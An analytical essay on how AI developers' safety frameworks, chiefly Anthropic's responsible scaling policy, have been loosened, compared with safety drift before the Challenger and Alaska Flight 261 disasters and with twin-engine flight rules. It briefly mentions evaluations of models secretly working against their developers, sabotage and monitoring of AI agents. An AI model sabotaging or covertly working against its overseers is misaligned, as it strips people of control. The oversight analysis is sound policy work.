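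All of this went through official channels. NASA made the rings a constraint on launching, so the shuttle could not fly until someone dealt with the problem or waived the constraint. Managers kept waiving it because earlier flights had succeeded. Thiokol, which made the boosters, eventually suggested that NASA treat the issue as closed, although the company did not expect to solve the problem soon. One manager explained afterwards that erosion "was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight". In Vaughan's account, the managers were mostly following NASA's rules, which makes the case very different from the usual story of workers taking shortcuts.

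The night before the launch, the forecast was about −1 °C. Thiokol's engineers worried that the rings would not seal properly in the cold, but had too few test results below 12 °C to know. NASA told them they would need evidence for their concern, so the lack of data counted in favour of launching.

Like NASA's managers, Anthropic's executives had to decide on ambiguous evidence. The managers seem to have persuaded themselves that there was little to worry about, but the executives switched on the ASL-3 safeguards when they couldn't rule out the danger.

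They had less reason for confidence than they thought. Fourteen flights with eroded rings and no disaster can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 19% per flight. That calculation also assumes the flights were alike, but no earlier launch was as cold.

NASA repeated the pattern even after learning about the first case. Insulation foam had broken off shuttle fuel tanks on at least 30 missions before a piece punctured *Columbia*'s wing and the shuttle was lost in February 2003. Months earlier, NASA had downgraded the foam problem from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item". Sedlar and colleagues also describe a study that found reports of anomalies fell in the years before each disaster. The researchers think this was probably because NASA had stopped seeing these events as unusual, not because it had fixed the problems.

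### How strong is the evidence for normalisation of deviance?

Sedlar and colleagues found 33 papers that applied the idea to high-risk industries, 14 of them about healthcare. Most used existing material, such as accident reports, rather than new data. The reviewers used a single coder, didn't formally assess the papers' quality, and describe their model of the process as preliminary and untested. They conclude that the field badly needs behavioural experiments.

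A bigger problem, which Dekker warned about in studies of violations, is that researchers usually start from an accident. According to one paper in the review, shortcuts rarely lead to serious process accidents and often help the organisation meet its targets. The literature is therefore good evidence that people get used to departures, but it gives little idea of how often this ends in disaster.

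The papers also use "deviance" for two different things. In many of their examples, staff skip steps, such as clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitor early to free up the operating room. This is much the same as a routine violation. In the *Challenger* case, NASA officially changed its view of what counted as a problem, which is much closer to revising a framework. However, the review left out industries without obvious physical dangers, such as finance, which might have more cases of executives rewriting policies.

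Normalisation of deviance doesn't fit Anthropic's main revision very well either. The process depends on people concluding from a lack of accidents that the standard was too strict, but Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little and that the higher safeguards were out of reach. That argument is closer to Rasmussen's economic pressure. The review describes another theory that fits the timing, in which an organisation starts out cautious, has few accidents, and then begins asking which precautions cost too much. Companies wrote their first frameworks in 2023 and were loosening them by 2025, before any serious public incident. But one would also expect this timing if the first frameworks were badly written, as Holden Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's was.

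### From 500 hours to 2,550

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The plane's tail contained a jackscrew, a threaded steel rod that turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that keeps the plane level. The nut is made of softer metal, so it wears instead of the rod, and it needs regular greasing. According to *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, about 90% of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away before the rest sheared off.

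The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the report of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, shows how the airline changed the time between greasings. (A and B checks are routine inspections.)

| Year | When the airline greased the jackscrew | Flight hours between greasings | Change from previous interval |
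|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Every other B check | 700 | |
| 1987 | Every B check | 500 | −29% |
| 1988 | Every eighth A check | 1,000 | +100% |
| 1991 | Every eighth A check | 1,200 | +20% |
| 1994 | Every eighth A check | 1,600 | +33% |
| 1996 | Every eight months | About 2,550 | +59% |

The airline shortened the interval between jackscrew greasings once, then made it about five times as long over nine years. In 1991 and 1994, the interval grew without anyone having to make a decision about the jackscrew, because greasing was still due at every eighth A check and the airline lengthened the time between those checks. The NTSB's chronology gives no separate reason for greasing less often in either year.

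A safety framework can weaken in the same way when a company keeps a promise but changes a definition that the promise depends on. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic kept its promise of ASL-3 security but widened the list of insiders whom that security did not have to stop.

In 1996 the airline justified its new greasing interval by pointing to the manufacturer's newer recommendation, which allowed up to 3,600 flight hours or 15 months between greasings. The FAA inspector responsible for the airline accepted this. The new interval was well within that limit, so the airline had a reasonable defence. But the manufacturer's older advice was to grease the jackscrew every 600 to 900 hours. In 1984 it had reminded airlines to do so every 600 hours, after operators had to replace three severely worn jackscrews that had each flown for less than 6,000 hours.

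After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA check changes to critical maintenance against the original design assumptions, support them with technical data, and have its engineers agree before an inspector approved them. The inspector who approved the 1996 change had relied mostly on a figure supplied by someone else.

The airline also lengthened the interval between wear checks from about 5,000 flight hours to 30 months, or about 9,550 hours, according to the news site BTW Media. Mechanics measured wear by how far the rod could move inside the nut. A new jackscrew allowed about 0.007 inches of movement and the limit was 0.040, which left 0.033 inches for wear. The designers expected 0.001 inches of wear per 1,000 hours, so reaching the limit would take 33,000 hours. But the NTSB lists six early jackscrews that wore at around six times that rate, when the manufacturer had evidence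 that airlines weren't greasing them properly. A nut wearing that fast would reach the limit after about 5,500 hours. Mechanics checking every 5,000 hours would find the wear just before the limit, but those checking every 9,550 hours would find it about 4,000 hours too late.

Each extension made the other more dangerous, because less frequent greasing made rapid wear more likely and less frequent checks made the wear easier to miss. The NTSB found that both extensions, and the FAA's approval of them, contributed to the accident.

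The airline also changed the grease, to reduce the number of types it used. The manufacturer said in 1997 that it had no technical objection, but warned that it hadn't finished testing the new grease and that some parts might need greasing at different intervals. It never finished the tests. The airline's two most relevant engineering managers could not explain how the change had gone through without approval from the internal board that was supposed to review it. The airline reported the change to the FAA in a monthly list, and the inspector later told investigators, "I don't know that anybody caught that or noticed it". Investigators ruled out the new grease as a cause of the wear, so the unexamined change happened to do no harm.

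The longer greasing interval alone does not explain the crash. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reports that inspections after the crash found problems in six of Alaska's 34 planes of this type. US Airways greased its jackscrews at the same interval and had no reportable problems in 62 planes. That difference is too large to be luck, so something else was going wrong at Alaska, such as mechanics doing the greasing badly or missing it.

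A short interval protects against mistakes like these. If a mechanic misses one greasing, the jackscrew goes 1,000 hours without fresh grease on a 500-hour schedule, and 5,100 hours on a 2,550-hour schedule. An airline whose mechanics do the job well every time could use the longer interval without much trouble, but Alaska and the FAA had extended it without establishing that Alaska's mechanics did.

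### A loosening that evidence supported

Regulators have also loosened safety rules successfully. From 1953, US regulators generally required twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to a usable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. This kept them off the most direct ocean routes. Jet engines then proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s, and airlines wanted to fly twins over the Atlantic because they burned less fuel than planes with three or four engines. In 1985 the FAA began allowing some twins to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it set out conditions for 180 minutes.

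For the 120-minute limit, the FAA wanted each combination of aircraft and engine to have no more than about 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and for 180 minutes about 0.02. An airline usually also needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before it could move up. Because both engines might fail for the same reason, the rules discouraged mechanics from doing the same job on both at once.

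After one engine fails, the danger is that the other will fail before the plane can land. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance is the shutdown rate multiplied by the length of the diversion:

- 120 minutes at the first rate: 2 × 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000
- 180 minutes at the second rate: 3 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000

The plane could fly 50% further from an airport, but the risk during a diversion was lower, because the FAA had asked for better engines in return. The FAA could also reverse the decision. In 2018 it cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140, because one type of engine might fail if it had to work harder for a long time after the other engine stopped.

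Airlines had a commercial reason to want longer flights by twin-engine planes, and Alaska Airlines had one to want less maintenance. The FAA approved both. The difference was that the FAA had a measured failure rate for the twin-engine planes and could see whether it got worse.

| Decision | Who approved it | What supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Launching with eroded O-rings | NASA's managers | Analysis of the damage and a record of successful flights |
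| Greasing every eight months | The airline and an FAA inspector | The manufacturer's newer interval |
| Twins flying 180 minutes from an airport | The FAA | Engine shutdown rates and experience at 120 minutes |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Anthropic's board | Experience with the old policy and a forecast of what rivals would do |

Anthropic's revision had more support than the airline's 1996 change in one respect, because the company had experience applying its policy. But that experience concerned the cost and difficulty of the safeguards, while the evidence for twin-engine planes showed that the danger itself had fallen.

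### Five small revisions

Small changes can add up even when every reviewer does a careful job. Suppose a company revises a safety rule five times, and each revision keeps 90% of the margin that was there before:

| After revision | Share of the original margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.9⁵ = 59% |

Each reviewer sees a 10% loss of safety margin, but after five revisions the company has lost 41% of the original margin. If the work needs at least 65% of that margin to be safe, the first four revisions are safe and the fifth is not, although it is no bigger than the others. A reviewer who compares the fifth revision only with the fourth has no reason to object.

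The calculation assumes that every revision goes in the same direction, which isn't true of AI frameworks. A fifth revision that added 20% to the margin would bring it back up to 79%. The calculation also treats safety as a single quantity, but a revision may strengthen a framework's rules on cyberattacks while weakening those on AI research, and no one knows how to add the two changes together.

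Still, the problem is realistic. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, though some of the changes were minor. Even Zhu's careful study of revisions compares each version with the one before it, which is the right way to test a company's changelog but doesn't show how far a commitment has moved since the company first made it.

### Where this comparison fails too

Drift is gradual, and nobody involved sees the whole of it. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in one step, after a year of internal discussion, and explained the decision at length. This was the largest loosening, and it resembles drift the least. Drift is a closer comparison for the smaller edits, such as the longer deadline for tests, the wider list of insiders, and Google DeepMind's change from a doubled pace of AI research to "historical rates".

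The people who caused the Zeebrugge disaster also worked in different departments and couldn't see how their decisions combined. Executives who revise an AI safety framework mostly lack that excuse, because they can read the whole document in an afternoon and compare it with the first version.

The excuse is stronger for the industry as a whole, because no company controls how far exceptions triggered by careless rivals will lower everyone's safeguards. Rasmussen describes a similar situation, in which the safe limit for one decision-maker depends on what the others have done. But AI companies can read each other's frameworks, whereas the shipping company's managers had little idea what other departments were doing.

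NASA and the airline also had hardware they could measure. Engineers could recover a used booster and see how deeply the gas had eaten into an O-ring, and mechanics could measure the gap in a jackscrew. The NTSB found that checks of the jackscrew on the plane were very unreliable, but the measurements still gave NASA and the airline a chance to notice that the safety margin was shrinking. Rasmussen writes that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." AI developers, by contrast, have test scores, which often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, let alone how far it is from causing a disaster.

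He notes that the nuclear industry faces a similar problem, because meltdowns are too rare and too damaging for engineers to learn from a series of them. The industry builds several independent protections and tests each one separately, so operators can check the parts of a safety argument even though they can't test the whole. AI companies can do some of this, for example by hiring people to attack their filters. This approach works less well against a thief or a model that looks for the weakest protection.

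The last difference is who has to agree to a change. Outside approval doesn't guarantee safety. According to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002), the NTSB found that the FAA had repeatedly let Alaska Airlines cut back on greasing and checks without good reason, and that its oversight of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. An approver who has too few facts may do little more than make a decision look safe.

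But the FAA could at least correct its mistake. After the crash it rejected the new grease and ordered airlines to lubricate these jackscrews every 650 flight hours. California's law and the European Code make developers explain changes to their frameworks, but neither requires a regulator's consent before a change takes effect. Rasmussen saw regulators moving in this direction in the 1990s. Technology was changing faster than they could write detailed rules, so they set general duties, left the details to companies, and asked for documents showing how the companies complied. Critics worried even then that this left too much to the companies.

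## Which lessons still hold for executives?

Regulators who leave the details to companies depend on those companies to manage their own rules well. Safety researchers have plenty of advice on how to do that, most of it from factories, railways and oil platforms. Six of their lessons seem relevant to AI companies, but each worked among frontline operators for a particular reason that may not apply to executives.

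### Write rules people can meet

Workers who can follow a rule and still finish the job have less reason to break it. Among North Sea workers, expecting to have to bend the rules was one of the best predictors of bending them.

Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy suggests that companies also respond better to rules they can meet. The policy required the company to make its models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) on chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of protection without something like the policy. The policy was largely why researchers gave priority to classifiers, the software that screens questions and answers. Much of the other work was dull and involved many departments. Engineers had to fit the screening into live products and keep its running costs low,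 other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocked, and partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same software. People with other priorities helped because they knew the company had publicly set this goal.

Work on the next level, ASL-4, lacked that urgency. Karnofsky found its goals "daunting and abstract". Anthropic could spend heavily on projects that would probably fail, or improve its security gradually and hope it wouldn't have to meet the requirements soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for the world record.

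A target can be achievable and still be the wrong one. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic put a lot of effort into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits make it harder to steal something as large as a model. Karnofsky thinks that was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew staff away from the many small, unglamorous fixes that protect against ordinary attacks.

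This evidence is limited because it comes from one company, and from the person who led the work on replacing its policy. Karnofsky also knows the jailbreak target was achievable because Anthropic met it, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2023. Anthropic met the target while it still faced the threat of a pause under its old policy, so its success doesn't show that a reachable target works without a threat. Karnofsky thinks the public goal mattered more than the threat. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has goals but no threat, should better show whether he is right.

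The main objection to applying these lessons to executives is that "unworkable" has two meanings. A British Rail shunter whose couplings wouldn't reach couldn't do his job within the rule, so he had to either break it by standing between the wagons or leave them unjoined. An AI company may call a commitment unworkable because keeping it would slow the company down. Suppose a company has promised to secure a dangerous model against theft before building it, and expects to be able to build the model in two years but to need five years to secure it. It can keep its promise by waiting three years. Its executives may be right that the wait would ruin the company, but the promise committed them to waiting.

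Operators often use the second meaning too, when they could wait for a shutdown but don't. But the lost time on an oil platform is a by-product of the check that the two-point rule requires, and a valve that allowed the same check in half the time would be an improvement. In a pause commitment, the delay is the protection, because it gives people time to build safeguards before the dangerous model exists. A company that shortens the delay without building the safeguards any faster removes some of that protection.

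Karnofsky would dispute this. He says a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to work on safeguards, give legislators practices they could adopt, and build agreement about the risks. On that view, a commitment that would slow a company too much to be kept has failed at its purpose. But the first version of Anthropic's policy promised to pause, and a company can't settle the purpose of its promise by citing the hopes of one of the idea's inventors.

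Anthropic has since adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from being used immediately to work on its successor, and says the company may lengthen the wait. Because the rule's purpose is delay, the time it takes is not a sensible reason to call it unworkable.

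The lesson holds for work that a company can finish, such as building filters, but only partly for a commitment to stop. A company that calls such a commitment unworkable should publish how long it would have to wait to keep it, because a three-year wait calls for a different response than a commitment that is impossible to keep.

### Change the rule openly

When supervisors tolerate a quiet breach, the written rule no longer describes how people do the job, and nobody with the right expertise checks whether the workaround is safe. A proposal to change the rule, by contrast, goes to someone who can test it and reject it.

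Karnofsky used a similar argument against keeping Anthropic's old policy until the company needed the policy's exception for rivals. He said Anthropic would have had two incompatible plans and would have had to tell staff, loudly, to work towards the Roadmap and not the safeguards in the official policy. That would have put staff in much the same position as the petrochemical workers who kept private "black books" on how to do the job.

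METR's original 2023 proposal for these policies asked any company that used an exception for rivals to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. A company that openly rewrites its policy in advance never has to make that announcement, a drawback of open change that rarely arises on a work site. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must still explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with competitors' if it goes ahead with a high-risk model, and what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. That is useful, but a section in a long report is much easier to miss than an admission that the company is breaking its own rule.

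Karnofsky also worries that critics' reactions to open revisions have made companies afraid to admit mistakes or change what isn't working. This could be a real problem, because a company that explains its changes gives critics more to object to. So far, reviewers don't seem to have penalized openness, since the Future of Life Institute's experts graded Anthropic's framework well above xAI's, which xAI changed without explanation.

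A company can explain why it changed its safety framework without listing what it changed. Zhu calls the explanation a justification and the list an enumeration, and argues that readers can audit a revision only with an enumeration. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, in almost the same words as California's law.

This lesson holds, and executives must do more than a plant manager to follow it. Workers at a plant will hear about a changed rule at the next shift briefing and can ask about it. Most people who depend on an AI company's framework will never read it, so someone else needs to be able to check it for them.

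### Involve those who must follow the rule, and those it protects

Hale and Borys want workers to help write rules because workers know where a rule fails. Karnofsky's history of the first AI safety policies gives a small example of what happens when they don't help. When he worked with METR on its proposals, he assumed companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would push back on anything they couldn't. He already doubted that a company could protect its models from the most capable states if powerful AI arrived soon, but he thought it was worth agreeing that such protection was desirable. He didn't expect people to read the resulting policies as firm promises that would be hard to revise.

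Anthropic took a different approach to the Roadmap. For each goal, staff asked who would need to be involved and whether those people thought it was doable. This is close to what Hale and Borys recommend, and it's a good way to avoid rules that nobody can follow.

But among frontline workers, the people who follow a rule are often the people it protects. A mechanic who helps write an isolation procedure knows which steps waste time, and also knows whose face is over the pipe. This gives the mechanic a reason to keep the rule strict as well as a reason to make it convenient. At an AI company, the staff know what a safeguard costs, but most of the people it protects are elsewhere. If the company consults only its staff, it will hear a great deal about which rules are too hard and much less about which are too weak. (AI researchers do worry about catastrophe, and several have left their companies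 over it, so the second kind of complaint isn't absent.)

At the moment, companies decide for themselves how much risk they may impose on the public and how much money or time they should give up to reduce it. Members of the public can have a view on both, even though most of them can't judge whether a classifier will stop a jailbreak.

It is harder to say who should speak for the public. Legislators are obvious candidates, but Karnofsky thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company's risk practices. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists partly for this purpose, but Anthropic created it. A company can also consult people privately, but if it chooses them, it can leave out those most likely to object. Anthropic privately showed drafts of version 3.0 to some people, and Karnofsky reports that many of them asked why it hadn't explained the change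 differently.

Publishing a draft for public comment would be a simple improvement. Anthropic's staff saw near-final drafts of version 3.0 of the policy months before the public did, so the company had time for a six-week comment period without delaying the policy. The comments wouldn't have bound the company, but people who had relied on the pause commitment could have objected while it still existed.

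Executives wrote the rule they must follow, so consulting the people bound by it is the part of this lesson they need least, but they do need to consult people outside the company.

### Do not rely on punishment

Researchers argued against relying on punishment at work because workers often break rules due to conditions they don't control, and because people who fear blame hide what happened.

Punishment might work better on companies than on frontline workers, because a company can calculate what a violation would cost and its executives decide over months, with legal advice. But the penalty has to be large enough to make compliance the better choice. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about a thousandth of one per cent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed. Fines this small probably work mainly through publicity. The law has applied only since January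 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether its fines change what companies do.

The evidence for publicity is better. After Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it published a report explaining why it believed they met the standard. Karnofsky has since seen many decisions about exempting customers from the filters or changing how the filters work, and he says people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. Having to explain changes discouraged those that increased risk, although the report didn't forbid any. But this worked on staff in the middle of the company, and executives may care less about having to explain themselves.

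Publicity also seems more effective at getting companies to make promises than to keep them. Altman matched Amodei's pledge on evaluators while the industry was watching. When OpenAI announced its weaker agreements in November, it cited the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside auditing. As Zvi points out, it didn't mention the pledge.

The other reason to withhold punishment is that it should make people more candid. Karnofsky expected Risk Reports to be more honest once a bad finding no longer triggered a pause, and the report of August 2026 was an early test. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the company's threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was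 more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

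Crossing the threshold would have had few consequences for Anthropic under its new rules. Williams and Freund explain that at this threshold the company commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. Anthropic still gave the public a firmer statement than the private evidence supported. It may have cut the caveat to protect confidential information, but it's hard to see what a rival would have learned from "roughly two". In Karnofsky's favour, Anthropic did write down its doubts and show them to METR. Removing the penalty may have helped staff be candid with each other and with a reviewer, but less so with the public.

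Three months later, Anthropic was less reassuring in its S-1, the registration document for its share sale. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). It may have been more cautious because companies can be sued over misleading statements to investors. Anthropic had also trained more capable models by then, so it may have been closer to the threshold.

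The lesson still holds for the people who work at these companies, though not for the companies themselves, which mostly design the conditions they complain about. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who, it says, broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. The account comes from Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, apparently a reprint of a CNBC story. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, staff who are afraid to talk to evaluators will report less, which is the problem just culture tries to prevent.

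### Measure each change against the first version too

Alaska Airlines could defend each new greasing interval by comparing it with the previous one, but the total increase, from 500 hours to 2,550, was much harder to defend. Anthropic's old policies make it possible to compare its current policy with the first one in the same way.

Its threshold for AI research is a good example, since Anthropic has defined it in three ways:

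| Policy | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| Version 2.2 | First threshold: the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Second: it could dramatically speed up progress |
| Version 3.0 | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 version | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |

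The July wording is Cotra's paraphrase, and it could be looser or tighter than version 3.0. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points a year on average from 2018 to 2024, and by 14 points a year in their fastest sustained stretch. The old threshold, double the average, would be 20 points a year. The new one, double the fastest rate, would be 28 and so harder to reach. But Anthropic now also has to count a speed-up that it expects but hasn't yet seen, so it could reach the threshold sooner.

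The comparison with version 2.2 is clearer because the current policy no longer has the lower threshold. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These are informal self-reports, and METR found that human researchers still direct the work. But a model that helps this much might have been close to the old threshold, and the current policy doesn't require the company to check whether it was.

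The first version of a commitment can also be mistaken, as Anthropic's three-month deadline for tests probably was. So a company should have to explain how its current version differs from the first, but should not have to undo the changes. The comparison also fails where the first version was blank, as it largely was for ASL-4.

The lesson holds within those limits, and it's probably the easiest of the six to adopt. A company could add one column to its changelog showing what the first version required.

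### Have someone independent look

HSE wants a competent person outside operations to approve any departure from an isolation standard. This works because the person understands the plant, doesn't have to meet the production schedule, and can refuse.

Anthropic began inviting outside reviews before it had to. METR lists a review of an early Anthropic report on sabotage by its models in October 2025, another on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and a test of the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents the same month. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of the survey, and said the company had overlooked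 the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

These reviewers mostly worked from documents that Anthropic gave them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal report of August 2026 for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it, but it did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

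Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for evaluators who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Outsiders used to test a model's final version just before release, which could not have caught the Hugging Face incident much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. Other risks depend on whether its monitoring covers everything and how staff respond to a warning, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

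Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the terms seem to have improved during the talks.

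Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information and won't need approval.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months, and will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly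 report to OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of what deep access can produce, although Anthropic says the assessment began well before the embedding arrangement and is separate from it. METR worked on it for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

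This range includes values above and below two, so it alone can't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the company has. METR was more cautious in its review of the August report and called an earlier crossing plausible.

Readers can't check either judgement properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's compliance with its policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show rivals how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, and if AI research is accelerating dangerously, it is about safety as well as business. But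 the redactions leave the public relying on METR's reputation.

METR has some protection against pressure from the companies it reviews. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company. But Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the people who run AI safety non-profits, and could be a major source of donations to them. The companies also choose their own evaluators, who could do little without access to the models.

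Karnofsky sees a risk for the company too. If a reviewer with access to its secrets criticises it unfairly, the company can hardly defend itself without revealing those secrets. That partly explains why version 3.0 set such a high bar for requiring outside review.

This lesson partly holds. Embedded evaluators have the knowledge and some of the independence of HSE's competent person, but they can't refuse permission. If METR concluded that Anthropic should not train its next model, it could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic could still train the model.

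### Six questions for two revisions

The six lessons also work as questions about a revision. The answers are quite different for Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to 3.0 and Google DeepMind's change from 3.0 to 3.1, which came two months apart.

| Question | Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the company meet the old rule? | Probably, by slowing down for years | Unclear from its account |
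| Did it change the rule openly? | It explained the largest change at length but fully announced only 28 of 86 | It fully announced 14 of 27, but none of the six weakenings |
| Who took part? | Staff, the board, the Trust and some chosen outsiders | Unclear; version 3.0 had already dropped the names of its review councils |
| What pushes it to keep the new rule? | Public goals, regular Risk Reports and the embarrassment of falling short | Mostly outside scrutiny of the framework |
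| How does it compare with earlier versions? | Weaker than version 2.2 and the first version on pausing | Stronger than 3.0 on balance, unclear against 2.0 |
| Did anyone independent look? | Nobody outside had to approve it, but METR has reviewed the Risk Reports | Nobody outside had to approve it |

DeepMind does better if one only counts changes. Anthropic gave up the most important promise in its policy.

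But Anthropic explained enough about that promise for people to argue with it. Karnofsky roughly estimated the delay the old policy implied, and Williams and Freund could say which parts of the argument they accepted. DeepMind's six weakenings may all be sensible corrections, but it fully announced none of them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it found the old commitments impossible, slow or badly worded.

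The fifth question matters most for DeepMind. Version 3.1 looks like an improvement over version 3.0, but some of the changes that strengthen it may only restore what DeepMind removed in 3.0. Comparing version 3.1 with version 2.0 would show whether they do.

For Anthropic, the baseline makes little difference, because its pause commitment is weaker than in either earlier version. The useful question is the first one, how long the company would have had to wait. An independent reviewer with access to its security plans could have checked Karnofsky's estimate of "potentially for years" before the board voted. A company with a lead of several months might consider a one-year delay but never a ten-year one, so the answer would have mattered.
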